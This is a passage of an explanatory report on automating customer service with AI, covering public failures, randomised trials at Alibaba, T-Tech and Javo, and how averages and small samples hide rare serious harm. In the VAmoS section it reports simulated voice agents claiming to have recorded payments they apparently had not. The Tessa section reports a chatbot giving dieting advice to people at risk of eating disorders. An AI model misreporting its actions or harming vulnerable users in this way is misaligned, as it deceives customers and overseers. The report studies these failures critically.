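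Customers can spot some errors immediately. McDonald's tried AI order-taking at its drive-throughs for three years before ending the trial, and Ivanova recounts that the system tried to add bacon to an ice cream and gave one customer an order for 260 Chicken McNuggets. Wrong answers about an airline's refund policy or a lender's late fees are harder for customers to notice, because the people who ask usually do not know the answer.

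### Surveys of firms that changed their minds

Surveys can in principle include firms that never make the news. The most relevant is a Gartner survey of 275 service leaders, in which 21% (roughly 58 organisations) said they had cut staff because of AI and about 7% (roughly 19) said they had rehired after earlier cuts. If all 19 had cut staff because of AI, about one in three of the firms that did so had since rehired. The share could easily be lower, because some of the 19 may have cut staff for other reasons. With only 58 firms, chance alone could also put the true share anywhere from about 20% to 45%.

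An IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives is broader but less relevant. Ivanova reports that only one in four of their AI projects had delivered the expected return, and 16% had spread across the whole company. Nearly two-thirds of the executives said that the risk of falling behind drives them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. These answers cover every use of AI, from marketing to software, and returns don't measure service quality, because a help desk can miss its savings target while serving customers well. Both sponsors also have a commercial interest in the subject, since Gartner advises companies on such decisions and IBM sells AI software and consulting.

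Neither survey measures quality, and rehiring is a poor indicator of quality loss. A firm may rehire because its business has grown, as Klarna's has, or may serve customers badly for years without rehiring because nobody there has noticed the problem. Even the well-known cases are hard to classify. Klarna stopped using some contractors' staff and then engaged two freelancers, which its managers may or may not call rehiring. Commonwealth Bank withdrew its cuts and let staff choose to stay, so it could truthfully say it had rehired nobody.

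### Why the public cases are a biased sample

The cases became public in different ways and at very different speeds, as the table shows.

| Firm | Who raised the problem | Time until a public correction | What the firm did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Its chief executive | About 14 months after the launch figures | Kept the assistant and began adding people |
| Commonwealth Bank | Staff and their union | About a month after announcing the cuts | Kept the 45 roles and apologised |
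| Air Canada | One customer | 15 months after the conversation | Paid when the tribunal ordered it to |
| Cursor | One customer, then many | Hours after the post | Apologised, gave a refund and promised to label AI replies |

Such cases are a poor basis for estimating how often automation makes service worse, because they include only the firms that were found out. Suppose 100 firms in each of two industries replace staff with AI. Service gets worse at five firms in the first industry and 60 in the second, but only three of those firms in each industry are found out. A newspaper reader would see three stories from each industry and could not tell that service had declined at far more firms in the second.

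Successes also go unreported. A firm whose AI system answers questions as well as its staff did has little reason to announce it unless it wants to impress investors or sell the system. The publicly known successes therefore come mostly from firms with a reason to advertise, and the known failures mostly from firms that were caught. Controlled studies avoid this problem because researchers choose what to compare before they know the result.

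The failures that become public are not typical. They tend to involve well-known companies, unionized staff, or customers who keep screenshots and are willing to go through a tribunal. They also tend to be failures that emerge quickly. Dell's home users waited more than two years for the company to bring support back. If a quality loss took that long to emerge at a firm that automated in 2025, it would not be public yet.

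Routine service measures did not give the first public sign of trouble in any of the four cases. The sample is also biased on this point, so it does not show that such measures never work. When a manager sees a jump in repeat contacts and has the faulty answer corrected within two days, the problem does not reach a tribunal or the press.

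## What do controlled studies find about AI and service quality?

If a firm gives its staff an AI assistant in January and customers' ratings rise in February, the assistant may have helped. But the staff may also have gained experience, or the angriest customers may have stopped contacting the firm when the January sale ended. Comparing ratings before and after can't separate these causes. Comparing the AI system's contacts with the staff's contacts in the same month removes the effect of the season, but the two groups of contacts contain different mixes of cases.

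Random assignment solves both problems. The firm randomly chooses which staff get the AI, or which customers deal with it, so the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. A sale or a postal strike affects both groups, so any difference too large to be due to chance comes from the AI.

An experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba shows that a before-and-after comparison can greatly overstate the effect of an AI assistant. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI in Action* that after staff received the assistant, their average rating rose from 3.16 to 3.27 out of 5 and their chats became 5% shorter. But colleagues without the assistant evidently improved too. When the researchers compared the two groups, they estimated that the assistant raised ratings by 0.04 points and shortened chats by 1.1%. The two sets of figures weight staff somewhat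 differently, but they suggest that more than half of the rise in ratings, and most of the time saved, would have happened without the assistant.

### AI that advises staff

Much of the early research concerned AI that helps staff rather than replacing them. The best-known study is *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. As Ni and colleagues summarise it, an assistant built on a GPT model helped technical-support staff resolve more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the less skilled and less experienced. Customer satisfaction and resolution rates changed little on average. Customers still dealt with a person who could discard a bad suggestion, so these results are a poor guide to what happens when the AI answers alone.

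Alibaba's first experiment tested an assistant of this kind on Taobao, its main shopping site. For four weeks in January and February 2024, the company gave the assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen staff out of 5,940 with less than a year's experience. When a customer wrote about a refund, an exchange or a late delivery, the assistant suggested a diagnosis and a solution. Staff could send the suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it, and they used it in about one chat in five.

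Staff with the assistant identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster. The share of ratings that were one or two out of five fell by 1.2 percentage points, from 35%. But customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. The study covered 2.56 million chats, enough to rule out a change of more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. Ni and colleagues explain that the assistant did not change what staff were allowed to do. If the rules forbid a refund, for example, staff may now refuse it more quickly and politely, but they still have to refuse it.

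Ni and colleagues also report that the assistant made the best staff worse. Among the fifth of staff with the highest earlier ratings, it lowered ratings by 0.28 points and raised three-day returns by 0.9 percentage points, while it raised ratings for the lowest fifth by 0.81 points. The researchers suggest that the best staff began switching between chats more and left customers waiting.

This pattern may be partly due to chance. Luck helps put some staff at the top or bottom of one month's ratings, so their ratings tend to move back toward the average the next month, with or without AI. The average rating of the lowest-rated fifth of staff with the assistant rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the effect that the researchers attribute to it. That would mean that similar staff without the assistant did not improve, which would be surprising given this tendency. The results for all staff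 together don't have this problem.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a longer trial, which followed 138 staff and more than 250,000 conversations for a year. Ni and colleagues report that the AI's suggestions sped up replies and improved customers' sentiment in that trial. But *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports that the AI did poorly when the firm had already let the customer down.

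### AI that answers customers

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* describes Alibaba's second experiment, which tested an AI agent that dealt with customers itself. The experiment ran from 15 to 31 August 2024 and involved 647 workers, 302 of whom were randomly assigned to supervise the agent. The agent handled simple, standardised problems while these workers watched and took over when necessary. They handled all other chats themselves, and the remaining 345 workers handled all their chats without the agent.

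The average rating across all chats did not change significantly. Ratings fell by 0.41 points in the simple chats, but these made up only 6% of the total, so the fall barely affected the average. Ratings rose by 0.09 points in the other chats, which people still handled, probably because the workers had more attention to spare.

The table compares the two experiments. The second column of results covers only the simple chats, and the 95% ranges come from the published standard errors.

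| | AI advises staff | AI answers simple chats |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in the experiment | 5,940 | 647 |
| Share of all chats that customers rated | 15% | 17% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −16.8% |
| Average rating, out of 5 | +0.04 (+0.01 to +0.08) | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) |
| Customers returning with the same problem | No change within three days (−0.4 to +0.4 points) | +2.3 points within seven days (−0.6 to +5.2) |

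A manager who tracked only ratings would conclude that the first system improved service and the second damaged it, but return contacts showed no clear change in either experiment. The two measures can differ because a customer may like the conversation and still have an unsolved problem.

Fewer than one in five customers left a rating, but the share was similar with and without the AI, which makes the comparison fairer.

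Both experiments report "no significant change" in return contacts, but the second also gives much weaker evidence than the first that they did not rise. Its best estimate is a rise of 2.3 points, and the data are compatible with a rise of five. The rise was statistically significant when the researchers analyzed the data by hour instead of by day.

Workers took over 65% of the AI agent's chats. The researchers matched each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start. Customers rated the chats that the agent finished alone 0.86 points lower than the matched chats, with no clear difference in return contacts. These customers would be expected to be happier than average, since nobody saw a reason to step in. Their low ratings suggest that they disliked how the agent communicated, as the researchers also believe.

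In chats where monitoring software had detected frustration and called in a worker, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in the comparison group, and the rate of return contacts was six percentage points higher. This comparison is biased against the AI because the comparison group includes many customers who had not become frustrated. Still, the transfers did not work well, as workers sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions in these chats than in others they took over. The researchers suspect that workers saw these customers as already lost.

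### New automation in place of old

AI has a better record when it replaces an older machine. *Voice-based AI in call center customer service* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied a large telecoms company that replaced its phone menu with an AI system that callers could talk to. For a time, callers spent longer with the machine and asked for a person more often, but complaints fell and stayed lower. Complaints fell for simple requests among both new and experienced users, and for complex requests as customers learned to use the system. When the system misheard callers, complaints and requests for a person rose.

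A manager who looked only at early demand for staff might therefore have scrapped a system that was reducing complaints. But the evidence for that early rise is weaker than the evidence on complaints. A 2020 draft of the study by Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Customer Service*, reported no significant increase in demand for staff. The draft's title also describes the study as a natural experiment, which usually means researchers analysed a change they had not assigned at random. If so, other differences between the groups of callers could explain part of the results.

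Complaints are also so rare that only a large study can measure a change in them. Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Does Customers' Emotion toward Voice-Based Service AI Cause Negative Reactions?*, examined 285,106 conversations at a Chinese telecoms firm that replaced its phone menu with voice AI in January 2019. Customers complained after 0.58% of these conversations. A firm would need about 60,000 conversations in each of two comparison groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth fall from that rate. The study's figures imply that 88% of the complaints followed conversations that software had classified as emotionally neutral, so a firm that looked only for angry language would have missed most of them.

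Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, had people check the answers. Their company, T-Tech, also tested a new AI agent against an older scripted bot that answered questions about a refer-a-friend programme. Both systems could pass a conversation to a person. For eight days the company randomly assigned customers to one or the other, with about 17,500 conversations in each group. The share of conversations that ended without a person (the containment rate) was 80.8% with the AI agent and 63.3% with the bot. Customers giving up could also raise that rate, but fewer of the AI agent's customers contacted the company again within two days (28.9%, against 34.1% for the bot), and customers asked for a person about equally often in both groups.

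Professional reviewers then judged 747 interactions drawn at random from the two groups, without knowing which system had produced them. An error counted only if at least three of five reviewers put it in the same category. They found at least one error in 25.9% of the old bot's interactions and 9.3% of the AI agent's. Customers' ratings did not reflect this improvement. They averaged 4.45 out of 5 for the old bot and 4.38 for the AI agent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Customers rated only about one conversation in ten.

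Most of the improvement came from a drop in one type of error, actions unrelated to the customer's needs, which fell from 17.1% of interactions with the old bot to 1.5% with the AI agent. Irrelevant advice rose from 4.4% to 6.6%, though that could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that the AI agent made fewer errors than the old bot, but it did not compare the agent's error rate with that of staff.

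The company monitored the agent for about five weeks after launch. On the 19 days with results, reviewers found errors in 1,644 of 13,615 consultations, or 12.1%, and the average rating in the four full weeks was about 4.1. Both figures look worse than those from the trial, but Stoianov and colleagues caution that the mix of conversations and how they were sampled may have changed. There was also no longer a comparison group that could show whether quality had fallen.

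Tests on stored conversations can't replace a trial with customers. In such tests, one version of T-Tech's agent matched staff replies more closely than the version the company chose. With real customers, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a staff member, compared with 84.4% for the chosen version. Reviewers also found critical errors in 2.8% of its conversations, compared with 0.9% for the chosen version.

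### How much loss would the firm accept?

An ordinary statistical test checks for any difference between the AI and the staff. If it finds no significant difference, the two may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. A firm that wants to use AI because it is cheaper needs to know instead whether service is worse by more than the firm will accept.

A firm can use a non-inferiority test to check whether any loss in quality from AI is small enough to accept. Before the trial, the firm sets a margin, the largest loss it would accept. Afterward, it calculates the range of differences compatible with the data, usually the 95% confidence interval. The AI passes only if the worst end of that range is within the margin.

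*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) used such a test to compare Javo, a sales AI, with human chat staff on 20 websites between May and September 2026. Among visitors who chatted with Javo, 11.26% bought, booked or became a qualified sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with staff. Javo's rate was 0.5% higher in relative terms, with a range from 5% lower to 6% higher. Javo passed because the plan allowed a loss of up to 10%.

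Passing the test doesn't show that Javo sells as well as people do, because a loss of 5% is still possible. Tannenbaum justifies the margin by Javo's lower cost, which was $0.06 per conversation compared with $3.40 for staff. A margin chosen this way is a commercial judgement about how much worse a cheaper service is allowed to be, and customers might choose a stricter one.

The firm must fix the margin beforehand, or it could pick one that the result is sure to meet. Tannenbaum's plan gives a margin of 10%, but the results use 7%. Javo passes both, but outsiders can do little to check when either margin was chosen. Tannenbaum, the paper's only author, founded the company that runs Javo and doesn't claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed. The comparison also covers only visitors who chose to chat. They could see beforehand whether an AI or a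 person would answer, so the two groups may have attracted different kinds of people.

The AI agent in Alibaba's second experiment would have failed under the same method if the company had decided in advance to accept at most three more return contacts per 100 simple chats, because the range extended to 5.2. An ordinary test, by contrast, found no significant change.

### What short trials miss

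Even a well-run trial can easily miss rare but serious harm. Alibaba's AI agent took part in 11,069 chats during the second experiment. If it had wrongly frozen one account in every 1,000, as in the invented firm, about 11 customers would have been affected, and perhaps two of them would have left a rating. Expert review can also miss rare faults. T-Tech's reviewers checked 722 segments of the new agent's conversations for critical errors, but a fault that occurs once in 1,000 segments has nearly an even chance of not appearing in a sample of that size.

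Trials also tend to end before customers leave or discover a mistake. The randomised comparisons at Alibaba and T-Tech lasted between eight days and four weeks. Alibaba gave the AI to all its workers the day after each experiment ended, so no workers were left without it to compare with when later problems emerged. Tannenbaum acknowledges that even five months is too short to measure repeat purchases or how much a customer eventually spends.

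The published trials also come from a narrow group of firms. Each of the four randomised trials from Alibaba, T-Tech and Javo's company had at least one author who worked for the firm. The websites in Tannenbaum's study had all agreed to take part, and many came through his own network of clients. Unwelcome results are sometimes published, as when Alibaba employees helped publish a fall of 0.41 points in ratings. But firms have no duty to disclose trial results they dislike, and nobody knows how many firms have withheld them.

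## Why do averages hide serious harm to a few customers?

A fault that affects one customer in a thousand can go unnoticed both in a trial of a few weeks and in a monthly report that covers everyone. Suppose 100 of the invented firm's 100,000 monthly contacts now end in serious harm, such as a wrongly frozen account, and the rest go as well as before.

### A fall too small to notice

Suppose also that every customer leaves a rating, which is generous to the firm, and that each harmed customer gives 1 out of 5 instead of the usual 4.5. The effect on the average is:

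100 × 3.5 ÷ 100,000 = 0.0035 points

The average falls from 4.5 to 4.4965, and a dashboard that rounds to two decimal places still shows 4.50. The average would fall by the same amount if 350 customers each gave a score one point lower because the hold music annoyed them.

Random variation in ratings would hide this change. If one customer in ten leaves a rating and ratings have a standard deviation of one point, chance can move the average by nearly 0.03 points from one month to the next, eight times the fall caused by the harm. The firm would need about 1.3 million ratings a month to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall, but it handles only 100,000 contacts a month.

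Other common summaries hide the problem too. The median rating doesn't change. Some firms track the wait that 95% or 99% of customers do not exceed, because the mean can hide a few very long waits, but a problem that affects 0.1% of customers falls outside both limits. A count of wrongly frozen accounts would rise from zero to 100, but only if somebody had thought to count them.

### How little a clean sample proves

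Quality reviewers can miss rare harm even when they read contacts one at a time, because they read only a sample. Suppose the firm's reviewers read 500 randomly chosen transcripts a month, and each has a 99.9% chance of being harmless. The chance that a month's sample contains no harmful case is 0.999 to the power 500, or about 61%. On average, the reviewers see their first case in the third month, after about 250 customers have been harmed, and they may well treat it as a one-off.

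Statisticians have a shortcut, the rule of three, for how bad things could still be after a clean sample. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance that n contacts contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one at which such luck would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

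After 500 clean transcripts, the true rate could still be 3/500, or 0.6%. At the invented firm, that would be 600 seriously harmed customers a month. By the same rule, reviewers need to read about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case when the rate is 0.1%. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours, or roughly a month's work for three full-time staff.

A firm can read fewer transcripts if it knows which contacts are most likely to involve harm. Suppose all 100 harmed customers are among the 2,000 who contacted the firm about a disputed payment. The rate of harm in that group is 5%, so reading 59 of its transcripts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case. The random sample of 500 would include only about ten transcripts from that group.

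These sums assume that reviewers will recognise a harmful contact when they read its transcript. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI voice agents on simulated calls to an electricity company, with another AI playing the customer. The simulated customer considered 2,072 calls successful, but 54% of them failed a check of what the agent had said and done. For example, the agent might say it had recorded a payment, and neither the caller nor a reviewer with only a transcript could see whether it had. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful cases, they need to read 6,000 transcripts instead of 3,000.

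The rule also assumes that the service stays the same, so a clean sample from March is weak evidence about a system the vendor updated in April.

### When the worse server gets the better score

Case mix made Klarna's satisfaction figure hard to interpret, and it can also reverse a comparison between staff and AI. Before automation, the invented firm's staff averaged 4.6 on easy contacts and 3.8 on hard ones. The AI system then takes over the easy contacts and scores 4.4, which is worse than the staff did on those contacts but better than they did on hard ones.

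| | Staff, before | AI system, after | Staff, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 easy contacts | 4.6 | 4.4 | None |
| 30,000 hard contacts | 3.8 | None | 3.8 |
| Average | 4.36 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

The AI system now appears much better than the staff, scoring 4.4 to their 3.8, although it serves its customers worse than the staff did. Its score is even higher than the staff's old average of 4.36. The drop in customer satisfaction is visible only in the average for all contacts, which falls from 4.36 to 4.22.

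A manager who compares the two right-hand columns might also give the AI system the hard contacts, where a mistake can harm a customer most.

The average for all contacts can also mislead if the mix of easy and hard contacts changes. Suppose the AI system's convenience raises the number of easy contacts to 170,000, while ratings for both easy and hard contacts fall 0.1 below the staff's old level. The overall average rises from 4.36 to 4.38 even though both groups of customers are less satisfied, an example of Simpson's paradox. The extra contacts may be useful, but they don't help the customer with a disputed charge.

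### Bank of America's fraud filter

When the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work in 2020, Bank of America was paying unemployment benefits for 12 states through prepaid debit cards. If a cardholder reported a withdrawal they had not made, the bank had to investigate. Its staff might compare the withdrawal's location with the customer's address, look at ATM footage or contact the customer.

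Reports surged that summer, and on 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter with three warning signs. If a report matched any of them, the bank rejected it without further investigation and, for most of the next six months, froze the account. The customer could no longer use the benefits on the card or receive new ones. The filter used simple rules rather than AI, but it replaced people's judgement about individual customers in the same way.

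The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found in its *Consent Order* (2022) that the bank relied on the filter alone to reject reports from more than 100,000 cardholders. Customers with frozen accounts went weeks, and sometimes months, without their benefits. Some missed phone and utility bills, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the repossession of their car. The bank accepted the order without admitting or denying these findings.

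The bank made it hard for these customers to get their cases noticed. In California its rejection letters did not mention the freeze, and its phone staff told some callers that the state had ordered it. The bank generally sent people to the state's employment department to prove their identity, although the department had answered and resolved only 1% of its calls in August 2020. Until 18 March 2021 the bank made an exception only for people whose complaints of hardship reached its executives through a legislator, a lawyer or the media.

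The executives therefore knew of some cases, so averages can't be the whole explanation. According to the CFPB, the bank knew or should have known before it started using the filter that it would make mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, the bank acknowledged that identifying fraud would require reviewing individual accounts in detail, which it called unmanageable at such volumes.

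But the bank could have learned that the filter was unreliable without reviewing every account, because it had a list of the flagged accounts and could have checked a small sample of them. If only one in 20 had been wrongly flagged, a careful check of 59 would probably have found at least one mistake, and a check of 400 would have given a fair estimate of how many there were.

The bank stopped relying on the filter alone in June 2021. Thirteen months later, the CFPB fined it $100 million and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it another $125 million (OCC, 2022). Both regulators also ordered the bank to compensate customers.

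### Tessa, a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders

Tessa, a chatbot that psychologists designed to help prevent eating disorders, shows how a system can pass a careful review and then change. Its answers were prewritten so that it could not generate its own. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that seven reviewers read Tessa's conversations with 2,409 users. Early on they found alarming replies, including one that congratulated a user who wrote that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones.

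The team rewrote such replies. In the last 26,305 user comments they read, they found a few minor errors and no serious ones. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that serious errors followed at most about one comment in 9,000, if the reviewers recognised every serious error and the comments were independent. All this reading took no more than 60 hours over six months, which is little time for a service that deals with vulnerable people.

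The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put the chatbot Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a generative AI feature that wrote new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA said nobody had told it about the change, while Cass's chief executive said the change was part of the contract. Either way, the psychologists' review did not cover the new answers.

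In May 2023, as NEDA was about to close its telephone helpline, a consultant named Sharon Maxwell tried the charity's chatbot, Tessa. Maxwell, who had had an eating disorder, asked how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. She posted about the conversation online and sent screenshots to NEDA, which took Tessa down within 24 hours.

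NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said such "off messaging" occurred in 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023). That is the same rate as the invented firm's, and it amounts to about 25 messages. Thompson told HuffPost that even 0.1% was unacceptable for harmful messages (*The National Eating Disorders Association Disabled Its Chatbot*, 2023).

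The 0.1% is also a poor measure of the risk to the people Tessa was meant to help. Thompson and Cass said that traffic had risen by 600% that week and that some visitors had been trying to trick the chatbot. Those visitors' messages and harmless greetings all increased the total number of messages. Somebody with an eating disorder who asked about food or weight may have faced a much higher risk than one in 1,000.

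A second person, Alexis Conason, posted that Tessa had given her the same advice, which is one sign that the bad messages were not scattered at random. If they had been, a person who received 20 messages would have had only a 2% chance of getting one. But many people may have been testing Tessa that week, and those who found nothing wrong had less reason to post, so two reports are weak evidence.

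There had been earlier warnings. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder charity reported that Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks, and Michigan Public reports that the wording was quickly removed. In early 2023, Cass said, it fixed another bad answer, this time from the generative feature. Correcting one answer helps the next person who asks the same question, but a system that writes new answers can make the same kind of mistake in different words.

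### Callers whom the software misunderstands

Some customers face a higher risk of harm every time they contact a firm. A voice system has to recognise what callers say before it can help them, and it makes more errors with some callers than with others. Researchers usually measure these errors with the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken.

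*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) is dated, but it is the best-known study showing how an average can understate a gap. It tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for black speakers, a little under twice the 19% for white speakers. But if a transcript is useless once its error rate passes 50%, then 23% of the black speakers' transcripts were useless, about 14 times the 1.6% share for white speakers.

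If one caller in ten belonged to the group with the higher error rate, the firm's overall error rate would be about 21%, hardly above the other group's 19%. Yet those callers would account for about 60% of the useless transcripts.

Speech recognition has improved a lot since then. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026), the best systems now have an average error rate of about 4.4% on a standard set of tests. But those tests count every word equally, and in a service call a few words matter far more than the rest.

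In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That* (2026), Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues had 78 people in the United States say where they were, using San Francisco street names. Fifteen speech models got 44% of the names wrong on average. They were right 64% of the time for people whose only primary language was English, and 46% of the time for people with a different primary language. The groups are small, with only 19 people in the first, and some of the models are small or old. A larger model got 27% of the names wrong, although its word error rate on the same recordings was only 14%. A taxi dispatcher who relied on the word error rate would underestimate how often the model gets the street wrong.

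Speech recognition errors also still differ between ethnic groups. Scott, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, linked errors in four commercial systems to differences in vowel pronunciation, and found the strongest effects for African American speakers in all four.

Speech recognition can also be less accurate for people with some illnesses. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, tested two fairly small models on recordings of 83 older people reading commands to a voice assistant. After adjusting for age and other differences, the word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for those with normal cognition, but no higher for people with mild impairment. The gap was narrower with the larger model, so the best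 current systems may do better. Cohn and colleagues also cite earlier research that found lower accuracy for older adults in general and for people with conditions that affect speech, such as Parkinson's disease and dysarthria, a weakness in the muscles used for speaking.

A transcription error harms a customer only if the system then does the wrong thing. Two tests of voice agents on whole service tasks are therefore more relevant to a firm than transcription error rates, although both used simulated callers and came from companies that sell AI agents or tools for testing them. In *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), accents reduced performance more than noise or interruptions did, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the vendor. Accents reduced the performance of xAI's system by 38% from its level in ideal conditions and barely affected Google's. A firm can't assume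 that its own system handles accents as badly, or as well, as the one in a published study.

Meyer and colleagues tested 14 more recent voice systems in September 2026. The systems completed 39% of calls from a quiet room and 9% of calls with a television on in the background. The average for all calls was 29%, which hides how much worse the systems did when a television was on. Someone phoning from a crowded flat or a hospital ward may not be able to turn it off. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't predict how often a typical firm's system fails.

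Even an average for one group can hide individuals for whom the system works much worse. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition* (2026) found a fairly good average error rate, just under 10%, for young British men with regional or other non-standard accents. The rate was much higher for one man from Bradford because of his accent, and for another because he spoke fast and ran his words together. The invented firm could pick out 59 transcripts from the right group, but real firms often can't because they rarely record how their customers speak.

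### If only the total matters

A defender of averages can reply that a firm should do the most good for its customers as a whole. If an AI system saves 99,900 people a little time and harms 100, the gains may exceed the losses, in which case stopping the system because of the 100 would make customers worse off in total. On this view, the firm should watch the average because it is the total divided by the number of customers.

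If firms averaged how well off their customers are, worse harm to one customer would lower the average further. But firms average ratings, which have a lowest possible score. A customer who lost her home because of a frozen account can't give a rating below 1, which a customer who was told the wrong opening hours might also give.

Suppose the system saves each of the 99,900 customers one minute, worth 30 cents, and this raises their ratings by an average of 0.01 points. They gain about $30,000 in total. The other 100 each lose $1,000 in fees, borrowing costs and time, or $100,000 in total, and their ratings fall from 4.5 to 1. Customers as a group are about $70,000 worse off, but the average rating rises by about 0.0065 points. It rises because each frozen account lowers the sum of the ratings by only as much as 350 saved minutes raise it, although it would take about 3,300 saved minutes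 to offset the $1,000 loss.

Somebody who cares only about the total therefore has to weigh each case by its severity. Doing so can still favor automation. If the 100 customers had lost $200 each, the system would have left customers $10,000 better off overall. Money is an imperfect measure of severity, because losing $1,000 does more damage to a family living on unemployment benefits than to a wealthy one.

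With severity weights, a few bad cases dominate the total, so it fluctuates from month to month, and a manager who wants a good result can set the weights low. The redress the CFPB ordered from Bank of America addresses part of this problem. The bank had to repay disputed transfers it had wrongly refused to cover and add a lump sum for the harm caused by the freeze. Customers who had lost more than that could send evidence to an outside administrator for individual review, so the bank did not have the final say on the losses from an eviction.

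People who care about fairness as well as total benefit will object to harming 100 customers to save the others a minute each, even if the benefits outweigh the harm. A firm could answer much of that objection by compensating the 100 out of the gains, but it would first have to identify them.

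## Why are harmed customers missing from the data?

A firm usually learns that it has harmed a customer when the customer complains, leaves or gives a bad rating. Many harmed customers do none of these, so the firm may have no record of the people it ought to compensate.

### Leaving and complaining

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways customers respond when a service gets worse. They can leave the firm (exit) or complain to it (voice). Lowenstein (2025) recounts that the idea grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's railways. They performed badly, yet there was no clamour for reform, because the most dissatisfied freight customers had switched to private truckers.

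When unhappy customers leave instead of complaining, the number of complaints can fall even as service gets worse. Suppose a bank normally receives 150 complaints a month. Its chatbot then gets worse, and 300 customers a month are annoyed enough to complain. If 200 of them switch to a rival without complaining, the bank receives 100 complaints, a third fewer than before.

Whether customers leave (exit) or complain (voice) depends partly on how burdensome each is. In a later essay, also called *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman explained that he had treated exit as generally no burden except for people who feel loyal to the firm, whereas voice takes time, effort and perhaps money. Customers with a good alternative should therefore tend to leave, and those who are attached to a firm or have few alternatives should be more inclined to complain. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure,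 Quality and Consumer Behavior*, found considerable support for Hirschman in data on complaints about local telephone service. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, developed a model in which voice is more likely in markets with few competitors, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines.

Customers who find it hard to leave may also find it hard to complain, or expect complaining to achieve nothing. Someone who has set up a dozen bill payments at a bank may put up with a bad help desk for years. And a customer who doesn't know that an answer was wrong has no reason to leave or complain. CTSI, the British trading standards institute, says surveys probably understate how much harm consumers suffer, partly because people can report only the harm they know about.

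### How many people complain

*Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases* (Best and Andreasen, 1977) is one of the oldest and most detailed surveys of complaints. Interviewers phoned 2,419 people in 34 American cities and asked about 34 kinds of product and service. Households had done nothing about 60% of the 8,063 problems they described and had complained to the seller about 31%. For another 6%, they had only switched brands or sellers, or changed their buying habits. Excluding remarks that were only about price raises the share of problems that led to a complaint to 42%.

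People complained more often when the fault was obvious. Among the problems that led them to call a purchase unsatisfactory, they complained about 66% of clear-cut faults, such as a broken item or a wrong bill, but only 42% of those that involved judgement, such as poor workmanship. They complained about two-thirds of their problems with appliance repairs but less than a third of those with legal services. Best and Andreasen suggest that people may be reluctant to antagonise a lawyer and can judge a repair more easily than legal work. Bad advice from a help desk, like bad legal advice, is probably harder to recognise than a broken appliance, and so less likely to prompt a complaint.

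When interviewers asked people who had rated a purchase as at least somewhat satisfactory how it could have been better, about one in six named a problem. More than a third of these remarks were only about price. The survey deliberately left out defects that customers can't detect, so it doesn't measure how often they occur.

Some groups may also notice fewer problems. Households with the lowest income, education and occupational status reported problems with 16% of their purchases, compared with 22% for those with the highest. Best and Andreasen doubted that poorer households were buying better goods, and thought they might expect shoddy ones or feel powerless to protest. Research described in *Unhappy customers* (2010) disputes the belief that poor, less educated, younger and minority consumers are less likely to complain. Both could be right, because these consumers could notice fewer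 problems but be no less likely to complain about the ones they notice.

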